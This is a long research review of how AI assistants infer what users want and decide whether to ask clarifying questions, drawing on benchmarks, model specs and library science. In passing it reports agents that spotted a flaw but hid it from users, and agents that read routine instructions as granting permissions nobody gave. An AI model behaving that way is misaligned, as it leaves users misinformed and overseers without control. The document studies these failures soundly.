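Direct questions work poorly for goals people can't state, so researchers have looked for easier ways for them to answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, started the current line of work by having a language model interview the user. The 388 participants had opinions on which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. For up to five minutes, GPT-4 asked some of them open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others invented cases to judge. A comparison group instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's verdicts on new cases.

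The interviews produced better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", an exception the written rule had missed.

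Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences, and saw no such effect. But they compared the share of "yes" answers between groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

People's past choices can be more informative than their instructions. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI while they could still see their choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of people's later choices from their earlier ones and 71% from their instructions. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so words could express these preferences, but people struggled to find them.

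Individual results varied widely around the averages. Past choices worked better for about half of the participants and instructions for about a quarter. Participants did no better than chance at picking which of the two the AI should use. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which gave past choices an advantage.

General statements about priorities seem to be especially unreliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 professionals pairs of email scenarios and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no overall relation to their choices, which mainly followed how much effort the email would take. The differences between prediction rules were small, but a rule weighted by participants' stated priorities predicted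 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than the 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally. A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

These findings support asking the manager about specific cases. If asked "What are your priorities for this client?", the manager may give a tidy answer about good relations. A question like "Last time a release slipped, would you rather have sent the finished parts first?" is easier to answer and closer to the decision. The analyst likewise learned the doctor's real objective by asking for typical cases.

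Users can also discover what they want by comparing contrasting drafts, which doesn't require a past case. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone when the assistant asks. The user realises that the essay should be personal but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. *DimSteer* (2026) builds on the same principle, that people recognise what they want more easily than they recall it. It gives writers adjustable controls for qualities they might not have thought to name, such as how deferential a message is.

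There is still little evidence that this helps real users. Kim's team trained a small model to offer options when a user seemed unsure, and randomly assigned 75 people to write with it or with one of two untrained versions. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for a version instructed to help users explore. If the three groups were the same size, the trained and ordinary versions differed by one person. Participants also finished faster with the trained model, though some found its options overwhelming.

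The assistant could show the manager three opening paragraphs instead of three whole emails. One could offer to deliver the finished parts on the original date. The manager would need only seconds to read them, but would see the partial-delivery option only if the model generated it.

Corrections require no extra effort, since the manager would edit the draft anyway. Bakal describes agents at work getting one unwritten convention after another wrong while the user keeps correcting them. The assistant can learn from each correction, but the reason for it is often unclear. The manager might delete the paragraph about partial delivery because the idea is unwelcome, or because they want to raise it by phone. The assistant could ask which, and save the answer as a rule for next time.

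It should also keep the edited drafts. When Spangher's team made their models rely more on stated criteria, the models lost some of the preference that the criteria didn't cover.

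## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An assistant that doesn't know what the manager wants can ask, but a manager who has to answer six questions might as well write the email. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer would improve the email and how much of the manager's time answering would take.

### The value of a question

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the assistant learns something before it acts. Pranav M R and colleagues write the value of a question as

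V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

- h is the conversation so far, including the request.
- a is the question, and o is the user's answer.
- y is a result the assistant could produce, such as one version of the email.
- U(y) is how much that result is worth to this user.
- E is an average weighted by probability. E_o averages over the possible answers, and the other averages cover whatever the assistant still doesn't know about the user.
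- max_y means that the assistant picks the result with the highest average.

V is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect with what it already knows. V is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. The only reason not to ask is therefore the burden of the question, and the assistant should ask if V is greater than that burden.

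Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the answer about the table is probably more useful.

Suppose the right draft of the email about the delayed release saves the manager ten minutes, a wrong draft saves nothing, and answering a question takes one minute. As before, half of the managers who send this request want a plain notice, 30% want a notice worded to avoid a penalty, and 20% want an opening for a smaller release. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to write a plain notice, which saves an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes.

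If the assistant asks what the email should achieve, and the answer settles which of the three emails the manager wants, the draft is always right and saves 10 minutes. If it asks whether the contract has a penalty clause, the draft is right 80% of the time, as calculated earlier, and saves 8 minutes. If it asks whether the manager prefers a formal or a friendly tone, and the manager would happily send either, the answer changes nothing that matters and the draft still saves 5 minutes.

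| Question | Minutes saved by the draft | Gain before cost | Gain after cost | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should the email achieve? | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.49 bits |
| Is there a penalty clause? | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 bits |
| Formal or friendly? | 5 | 0 | −1 | up to 1 bit |

An assistant that can open the contract doesn't need to ask about the clause. If it finds the clause, the manager's intent is settled, and no question would save as much as a minute. If it finds no such clause, a plain notice is right 71% of the time, and asking what the email should achieve saves another 2.9 minutes, not counting the time spent asking.

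### Why information gain can pick the wrong question

Some earlier systems ranked questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the intent, measured in bits. In the email example, if half of managers prefer a formal tone and half a friendly one, asking about tone resolves one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.88 bits for asking about the penalty clause. These systems would therefore rank the question about tone higher.

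Bits measure how evenly balanced the possibilities are, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. An answer is valuable only to the extent that it could change what the assistant does in a way that helps the user. Information gain is a reasonable substitute for that value when all mistakes are about equally serious, as in a guessing game, or when nobody can estimate the harm they would do, but office work rarely meets either condition.

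### How the cost of a mistake changes the decision

Even a wrong draft often saves some time, despite the earlier assumption that it saves none. A manager who gets a plain notice but wants to offer a smaller release might get the right email quickly by typing a one-sentence correction. Suppose the wrong draft then still saves eight minutes. Without asking, the assistant saves an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8, or 9 minutes. Asking what the email should achieve raises this to 10, but the question takes a minute, so the two options are equal. If a wrong draft saves more than eight minutes, the assistant should write the email without asking.

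When a question would settle the matter completely, the rule reduces to

ask if e × (R − W) > c

Here e is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, R is the value of a right result, W is the value of a wrong one, and c is the burden of asking. If the question takes one minute and a right email is worth ten minutes, the threshold for asking depends heavily on the value of a wrong email.

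| Effect of a wrong email | R − W | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| The manager corrects it quickly, and it still saves 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 50% |
| The manager throws it away | 10 minutes | 10% |
| An agent sends it, and repairing the damage takes an hour | 70 minutes | 1.4% |

Nobody can take back an email that has triggered a contractual penalty. If an agent had to send something without asking, a plain notice would lose the manager 25 minutes on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 60). Asking first would instead save 10 minutes, an improvement of 35 minutes. The same question only broke even when the draft could be corrected.

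An agent seldom has to send something, though. If it can leave the email in the drafts folder, the manager will throw away a wrong one and lose nothing more, so the question is worth 5 minutes again. The formula covers this case, because saving a draft is one of the results y the agent can choose. An irreversible action makes a question very valuable only when the agent has no harmless alternative.

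A mistake is also easy to correct only if the manager notices it. If an assistant treats every draft as harmless because a person will check it, it is relying on the manager to remember the clause.

The assistant's estimate of e may also be wrong. An assistant that is 95% sure the manager wants a plain notice expects to gain only half a minute from asking, so it won't ask, even though the real gain is 5 minutes. Pranav M R and colleagues stress that assistants rarely know in advance which missing information matters most, so they have to predict it. The rule can't correct a bad prediction, and it gives no weight to an intent the assistant hasn't thought of.

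### Horvitz's principles and assistance games

This way of deciding when to ask is older than language models. Pranav M R and colleagues draw on principles that Eric Horvitz published in 1999 for software in which either the program or the user can take the next step. One is to consider "uncertainty about a user's goals", and another is to use "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" while taking the burden of the dialogue into account. Horvitz's main example was a program that read a user's email and could add a meeting to the calendar, ask whether to do so, or leave the user alone. The best choice depended on how likely the user was to want the help.

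Horvitz treated asking as a feature of good software. In an assistance game, the machine's own objective can give it a reason to ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine benefits from finding out what the person wants.

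Suppose an agent has written the email and must decide whether to send it. It estimates a 70% chance that sending it would save the manager 10 minutes and a 30% chance that sending it would waste an hour.

- Sending without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60, or −11 minutes.
- Not sending is worth 0.
- Asking "Shall I send this?" is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7 minutes, because the manager approves the good email and stops the bad one. After the cost of the question, it is worth 6.

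In general, if U is the value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least the larger of 0 and the average of U, which is the best the machine can do without asking. This result interests AI safety researchers because it gives a machine a reason to let people stop it.

The argument holds only if the machine is uncertain and the person answers well. A machine that is sure of the goal, rightly or wrongly, will assign no value to asking. If the manager clicks "yes" without reading, the approval is worth no more than sending without asking, which was −11 minutes, and the question takes another minute. An agent that requests approval for every small step makes careless approval more likely, so needless questions can make the important ones less useful.

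### Questions that pay off only together

Judging each question separately can also lead an assistant to ask too little. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that a question may be useful because its answer makes another question worth asking.

Suppose instead that the manager should offer the client a smaller first release only if the finished parts work by themselves and the client has staff free to install them. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. If either fails, the manager should send a plain notice. A plain notice is therefore right 75% of the time and saves 7.5 minutes on average.

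If the assistant asks whether the finished parts work by themselves and the answer is "no", a plain notice is certainly right. If the answer is "yes", a plain notice and an offer of a smaller release are each right half the time. Overall, the assistant is right 75% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked. The same is true if it asks only about the client's staff.

But if the assistant asks about the staff whenever the first answer is "yes", it always writes the right email. This saves 2.5 minutes and takes an average of one and a half questions, which leaves a gain of one minute after subtracting the time spent on questions. An assistant that weighed each question separately against the time it takes would have asked neither. If the manager knows the answer, the assistant could gain even more by asking a single question that covers both conditions, "Could the client use the finished parts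 on the original date?"

### Alternatives to asking

A clarifying question makes the user respond before they get any result. An assistant can often discover a misunderstanding, or limit its effects, with less effort from the user.

The assistant can state its assumption below a plain notice of the delay, for example, "I've assumed that the contract doesn't penalise written notice of a delay." Suppose every manager takes six seconds to read this. The 30% whose contracts do penalise it reply that the assumption is wrong, and the corrected email still saves them 8 minutes.

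An AI system can also offer several versions, or one version that serves several intents. The earlier hedged reply, which warned about penalties and included an optional offer of partial delivery, was worth 79% as much as a perfect reply, or 7.9 minutes in this example.

| What the assistant does | Minutes saved, after all costs |
|---|---|
| Writes a plain notice and says nothing about its assumption | 5.0 |
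| Asks about the penalty clause, then writes | 7.0 |
| Writes a plain notice and states the assumption about penalties | 7.3 |
| Writes the hedged reply | 7.9 |
| Asks what the email should achieve, then writes | 9.0 |

These figures are illustrative, but there is a general reason why stating the assumption can work better than asking about the clause. Everyone who is asked a question has to answer it, while only users for whom the assumption is wrong have to correct it. When most users would confirm the assumption, stating it usually takes less effort overall.

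The estimate that asking about the email's aim saves 9 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes that all managers can say what they want. If those who would like a smaller release don't think to mention it, the assistant can't tell them from the managers who want a plain notice. Asking then saves only 7 minutes after subtracting the time the question takes, which is less than the hedged reply saves. Even if everyone answers perfectly, asking saves only 2.1 minutes more than the hedged reply, before subtracting that time. Questions are therefore less useful for an assistant that already writes good replies without asking.

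For longer tasks, an agent can show a plan before it starts. Suppose the release affects forty clients and the manager asks the agent to inform them all. A list of who will receive which message takes a couple of minutes to read and could prevent forty wrong emails. But a plan exposes a gap only if it mentions the missing fact. The manager will probably approve "Write the notice, then send it to each client," but a plan that includes "check each contract for penalties" would remind them of the problem.

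Unlike the other options, taking a reversible step helps even when the assistant hasn't noticed that anything is missing. An agent that works on a copy of a file, or saves emails as drafts, limits the damage from mistakes that neither it nor the user foresaw. It can also start with work that every interpretation requires, such as collecting the clients' names and the new delivery dates, and put off its question until the answer would change something. But a question sent after the manager goes home can delay the email until morning, even if it takes only a minute to answer.

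### How well agents choose their questions

Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gain from asking questions during long tasks. They used the deletion procedure described earlier to make 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests, which cover the use of many different software tools, office work at a simulated software company, and repairs to real programs. Agents attempted each task with and without access to a simulated user, a language model that could supply the deleted information.

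Asking questions recovered a significant part of the performance the agents had lost, but usually not all of it. Pu and colleagues take this to mean that a missing fact can cause further mistakes once work has begun. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the program repairs, where it did as well when it could ask questions as it had with complete instructions.

GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other models and improved a lot overall, but gained less from each question. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked more selectively and gained more each time. Pu and colleagues consider the agents that gain the most per question to be the strongest.

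Gain per question helps identify wasteful questions, but it is a poor target. Suppose one email assistant asks only about the penalty clause. Its question saves the manager 3 minutes, or 2 minutes after subtracting the time the question takes. Another assistant asks about the clause and, if there isn't one, asks what the email should achieve. It asks 1.7 questions on average and saves 5 minutes, or 3.3 minutes after subtracting the time the questions take. Its gain per question is slightly lower (2.9 minutes), but it saves the manager more time overall. An assistant should keep asking as long as further questions save more time than they take, even if this lowers its average gain per question.

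Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive questions seemed by describing the user as anything from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. When interruptions seemed more disruptive, agents asked fewer questions and gained more from each, but ran a higher risk of failing the task. An agent following the decision rule would change in the same way. The result suggests that developers can influence how often an agent asks by telling it how busy the user is, but it doesn't show that the agents asked the right number of questions in either case.

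Some of the questions that didn't help were badly aimed, asked several things at once, or concerned details that didn't matter. In other cases the agent misread the answer or didn't use it. Some models asked too much, while the others were much more likely to ask too little and proceed on wrong assumptions. These faults were more common in failed attempts, so Pu and colleagues identify the quality of questions as a key obstacle.

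Methods that made the agent plan or reflect more did better on the tasks that were impossible without the missing information, especially when the agent could ask for it. These methods also made the agent ask more questions, some of them unnecessary, and the simpler methods tended to do best overall.

The LHAW results may overstate how much asking helps, because the simulated user always has the missing information. A real manager may not know whether the contract has a penalty clause, or may answer a different question from the one the agent asked. The models date from late 2025, so the rankings are out of date, but the reasons questions fail are probably less so.

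Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested the choice of question by itself in *QuestBench*. They took problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, removed one necessary fact from each, and had models choose from a list the question that would supply it. In terms of the formula, only one question on each list had any value.

Models did very well on the mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. They struggled to do so even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. Recognising that a fact is needed is therefore a different skill from using it. In the email example, a model may be able to word a notice correctly for a contract with a penalty clause, yet ask the manager about tone rather than whether the contract has such a clause.

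Huang and colleagues published later work in August 2026 that found difficulties similar to those in *QuestBench* when several facts were missing. Both tests listed the options, which an email assistant has to think of for itself. But a logic problem has one right answer, so a model can't make up for a poor choice with a hedged reply.

### When Claude Code stops, and when users interrupt it

Data from real use give some idea of how agents ask questions outside such tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* lists the most common reasons for these pauses and for interruptions by users.

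| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To present a choice between approaches | 35% | To provide missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Darwin AI calls the tendency to stop on hard tasks "a meaningful safety property". It is encouraging that Claude Code asks more often on harder tasks, where it has more chances to go wrong. But the figures don't measure how often it should have asked. Hard tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent could ask twice as many questions and still leave a larger share of the gaps in the prompt unmentioned.

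Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude does miss some gaps in its context. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied technical context that Claude presumably hadn't found or requested. The data can't show how many of those users would have answered a question in time, or how many gaps nobody noticed.

Comparing the two rates directly is also misleading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code stopped itself on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, but a good question from Claude may prevent an interruption, and an early interruption may prevent a question. Interruptions are uncommon anyway, as even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's steps pass without intervening.

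In the same report, Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, while experienced users let Claude Code work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is some evidence that people find frequent requests for approval too burdensome. It also means an agent can't count on its user to read every step, so it becomes more important to ask about the few actions that would be hard to undo.

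### What OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models to do

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, including when to ask questions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists among the weaker defaults. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

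OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One reason given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and describes a longer discussion of how to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. Under this guidance, the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can. It should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, or if it sees an opportunity they might want. It should ask for clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative.

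For the email, this would favour the hedged reply over a question, and a warning over writing a plain notice without comment. Once the manager remembered the penalty clause, they would presumably not endorse sending written notice. The new text includes a similar case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. An assistant that believes the manager would prefer a smaller release may therefore suggest one to the manager, but shouldn't offer it to the client.

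Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also adds guidance on how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. The model might then need to ask fewer questions. Mowshowitz notes that it should use such context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request.

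In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith instruct Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to read it "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. They also tell Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

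Read strictly, that last instruction would not cover the manager's email, because the request is underspecified but not ambiguous. The constitution's guidance on attending to the goals behind a request is more relevant. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user mentioned, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, it should write the notice and mention that the contract may contain a penalty.

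In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also list checking in or asking "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among behaviours that make Claude more annoying and less useful. They don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user requests them. Both instructions fit the decision rule. A question about a simple, correctable task often isn't worth interrupting the user.

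Neither company states how likely or how serious a mistake must be before a model should ask. Words such as "appropriate", "genuine" and "necessary" leave that to the model's judgement, which has to come from training. Mowshowitz argues that the examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

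Being unsure what the user wants is different from being unsure what the user has authorised. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone had granted. Such an agent may be confident about the goal and see no reason to ask, so a rule to ask when unsure won't stop it.

Developers who build on these models can set clearer limits themselves. For the email assistant, they might write: "Save emails to clients as drafts. Ask before sending one. If you rely on a fact you haven't checked, say so above the draft." The software should also block sending until the manager approves, so the limit holds even if the model misreads the instruction.

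## Asking users what the answer is for

An assistant that needs more detail about the manager's email could ask how long and formal it should be, how much to say about the cause of the delay, and whether to offer the client something in the meantime. The answers are connected because they depend on the email's purpose. A manager who hopes to secure the renewal will probably want a warm tone, a fuller explanation and an offer, while one who only needs a written record of the new date will want none of these. An assistant that asks what the email is for can work out most of the details itself, which is why that question was worth more than any other in the earlier calculation.

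Knowing the purpose can also settle details that nobody would think to ask about. For example, the developer's text-to-speech engine ruled out tables as well as ellipses. But people don't always give their purpose when asked, and sometimes they don't know it. Librarians faced both problems decades before AI assistants existed.

### At the reference desk

Librarians call the conversation in which they work out what a visitor needs the reference interview. Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), based an account of it on long taped interviews with specialist librarians, whose visitors were often engineers and scientists. Taylor distinguished four levels of a need:

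- The visceral need is the actual, unexpressed one. It may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction.
- The conscious need is one the person can describe to themselves, though probably in a rambling way.
- The formalised need is a clear statement of what they are unsure about.
- The compromised need is the question they put to the library, after reshaping it to fit what they think the library can deliver.

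The manager may start with an uneasy feeling about the client, then think, "I have to handle this delay without losing them." But assistants write emails, so the manager asks for one. According to Taylor, a good librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalised one, or even the conscious one, before searching.

The librarians asked about the subject, the visitor's objective and background, how the request fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the visitor would accept. Taylor thought the objective was probably the most critical of these, because people who can't define what they want can often still explain why they need it. One visitor asked for a directory address and turned out to need a search on moulds. Another wanted to check that a certain place existed, which led to a search on rat repellents.

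These are librarians' recollections of their own successes, and Taylor noted that nobody had any quantitative data on the process. Still, the stories fit a later explanation of why people ask for the wrong thing. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, pointed out that search systems look for the document that best matches a request, which assumes people can specify the information they need. But a document describes what its author knows, while a request comes from someone who has noticed a gap in their knowledge and usually can't say exactly what would fill it. Belkin and colleagues therefore suggested that a system should ask people to describe their problem, then work out itself what information would help.

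The researchers interviewed 35 people about their problems and turned each description into a network of associated words. From the structure of the networks, they judged that matching documents to the request seemed suitable for only two people. This doesn't show that a different system would have given the other 33 better documents.

### Neutral questions

Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, turned the idea into an interviewing technique. They treat a search for information as an attempt to make sense of a situation, so the librarian asks about the person's situation, the gap in their understanding, and how they expect to use the answer. By 1986, Dervin, Dewdney and a colleague had taught the technique to more than 700 librarians in North America.

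| What to find out | At a library | For the delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "What are you working on at the moment?" | "How do things stand with this client?" |
| Gap | "What have you not been able to find out?" | "What are you unsure about telling them?" |
| Use | "How are you hoping to use this information?" | "What would you like the client to do after reading this?" |

The library question about use comes from a chat that Radford and Connaway (2007) quote in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, and the other wordings are illustrations. All six are open questions, which people answer in their own words. Radford and Connaway also quote a closed one, "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" A closed question is quicker to answer, but it works only if the librarian has already guessed the right alternatives.

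None of the questions in the table begins with "why". Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, observe that trainers often advise librarians against asking "Why do you want this information?" The question is ambiguous and can produce unhelpful or even hostile replies. Users may think they have to justify themselves. Dewdney and Michell recommend either asking a neutral question or putting the "why" in context. An assistant could provide that context by first giving its reason for asking: "The best wording depends on what happens next with this client. What are you hoping for?"

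A field experiment offers some evidence that the technique works. At three public libraries in Ontario, 24 reference librarians were trained in neutral questioning, in a set of skills borrowed from counselling, or not at all. The researchers recorded the librarians' conversations with 334 visitors before and after the training, and 236 visitors rated the help they got. Visitors received significantly more helpful answers from the librarians trained in neutral questioning than from either other group. With so few librarians in each group, a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. The training also covered the whole technique, so the experiment can't show how much the question about use contributed.

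Neutral questions also suit an AI assistant because users can usually answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a trade-off in questions about software tasks. Anybody can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer may not help much. A question about the internal state of a program's cache could get exactly the right information, but most users wouldn't know the answer. The manager probably can't say which contractual terms apply to written notice, but does know what the client is like and what would count as a good outcome.

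Some AI developers have written similar instructions. *IntentRL* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent that clarifies requests before a long research task. The agent must ask one short question about the most critical missing information, such as the user's goal or an unstated constraint, and offer two or three possible answers. It must not ask questions that merely rephrase the request or break it into parts the user has already mentioned. This combines the aim of a neutral question with the convenience of a closed one, but the suggested answers make the user more likely to choose one of the agent's guesses than to describe something else.

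### What a purpose leaves open

Knowing a user's purpose helps an assistant decide which facts to look for, though it doesn't supply them. If the manager says, "I want to keep this client," that doesn't reveal whether the contract has a penalty clause. But someone trying to keep a client would want to know about penalties, past complaints and the renewal date, so the assistant can search for those without asking anything else.

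People with the same purpose may also prefer different ways of achieving it. One manager trying to secure a renewal might write three frank sentences and follow up by phone, while another might explain everything in the email. And users have standards they wouldn't mention even if asked about their goals. Askell and Carlsmith call these "background desiderata" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and give the example of a programmer who expects the assistant not to switch programming languages. The programmer's existing code is better evidence of this expectation than a statement of purpose would be.

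Sometimes the person asking doesn't know the purpose because someone else thought of the question and sent them to ask it. Researchers who study libraries call this an imposed query. One of Taylor's librarians described highly competent researchers who came to the desk as messengers for a vice president. The librarian had to find a way to bring the vice president into the conversation without undermining the messenger. If the manager's deputy types the request for the email and the assistant asks what it's for, the deputy may only be able to guess. The assistant could instead write a question for the deputy to forward, or draft a version of the email for each likely purpose.

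Even a manager who answers the question may leave out a goal they have never put into words, so an open answer doesn't rule out the smaller first release.

### The XY problem

Programmers call a request that conceals its purpose an XY problem. A person needs help with Y, thinks X is the solution, and asks only about X. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, give the example of someone who asks how to install a louder car stereo because the engine is making a terrifying rattle. Explaining how to install the stereo would answer the question but leave the person with a failing engine.

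In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how AI agents respond when users propose the wrong solution. They took tasks from six existing tests and added a misleading suggestion to each. For most of the tests, a language model wrote the suggestions after seeing the correct solution. Each suggestion had to begin with "I think" and sound confident, like a user who has misdiagnosed a bug. For the customer-service test, experts wrote rules for selecting from a few wrong beliefs, such as that an upgrade to business class would solve a passenger's problem.

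The original task and its scoring stayed the same, and the suggestion was never an order, so an agent could always ignore it and succeed. The researchers measured the relative change in the score:

Δ = (score with the suggestion − original score) / original score

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, completed 67.4% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench without the suggestions and 36.0% with them, a relative drop of 46.7%. That was the largest drop on any complete test, though all three Gemini models had larger drops on the airline tasks within the customer-service test.

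| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
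| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
| MCP-Atlas (research with many tools) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

The only score that rose was Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-bench Pro, by three tasks out of 200. Its score fell by 6.5% on the tasks it had solved without the suggestion, so the bad advice probably didn't help it. But a drop measured only on previously solved tasks overstates the harm, because agents sometimes fail on a second attempt anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 failed a quarter of the Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved before, but its overall score fell by only 9.1% because it also solved some that it had previously failed.

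Comparisons between the models need some caution. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude and GPT-5.5 also attempted fewer tasks in several of the tests.

An agent that can check its work is partly protected from bad advice. When Wu and colleagues told two Gemini models to follow the misleading suggestions exactly, the models still solved 50% and 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. An email assistant has no similar way to test a draft before the client replies.

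### Noticing a mistake without mentioning it

Some of the failures on the customer-service test came from agents that had recognised the problem. In about 92% of conversations, the three Gemini models noted in their reasoning the flaw in the user's idea or the company policy against it, but in 23–34% of those conversations they never told the user. In the manager's case, a similar assistant would work out that written notice may trigger a penalty, then send a cheerful draft without a warning.

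The simulated customers dropped the idea as soon as the agent objected or ignored it, so the researchers also tried a pedantic customer who gave way only after a full explanation. This made the Gemini models' drops larger in seven of nine comparisons, but never by more than about five percentage points. In one conversation, an agent correctly refused compensation for a completed flight, but transferred the call after the customer asked whether it was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor. When the researchers told the agents to expect customers to insist and to explain their reasons, the drops on airline tasks shrank from 52–53% to 16–29%.

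The Gemini models also did better when given a general warning about the XY problem, with instructions to identify the user's underlying goal and evaluate suggestions critically. With the warning, their performance on the customer-service test dropped by 7–20% instead of 26–37%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered completely on Terminal-Bench. But the warning made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified. A warning that quoted the exact misleading suggestion worked much better on most tests, though in practice no developer could write one in advance.

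*XYEval* covers only part of what it takes to find a user's purpose. Its prompts include both the real task and a bad suggestion, so an agent has to resist the suggestion but doesn't have to discover the task. By contrast, the person with the rattling engine mentions only the stereo, and the manager mentions only the email. The suggestions in *XYEval* are also always wrong, so an agent that dismissed everything users proposed would score very well, even though it would be very unhelpful in practice, where some suggestions are good.

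### Context seeking in health

Medicine provides some evidence on both asking for context and being too suspicious. Someone who asks an assistant whether a painkiller is safe may not know to mention that they are pregnant or take another medicine.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 physicians. One of its seven themes is context seeking, which measures whether a model recognises that it lacks important information and asks for the facts that would help most. Models at the time tended to do worse on this theme than on recognising emergencies. HealthBench scores only the next reply, so a model can get credit for asking a good question even if it wouldn't use the answer well.

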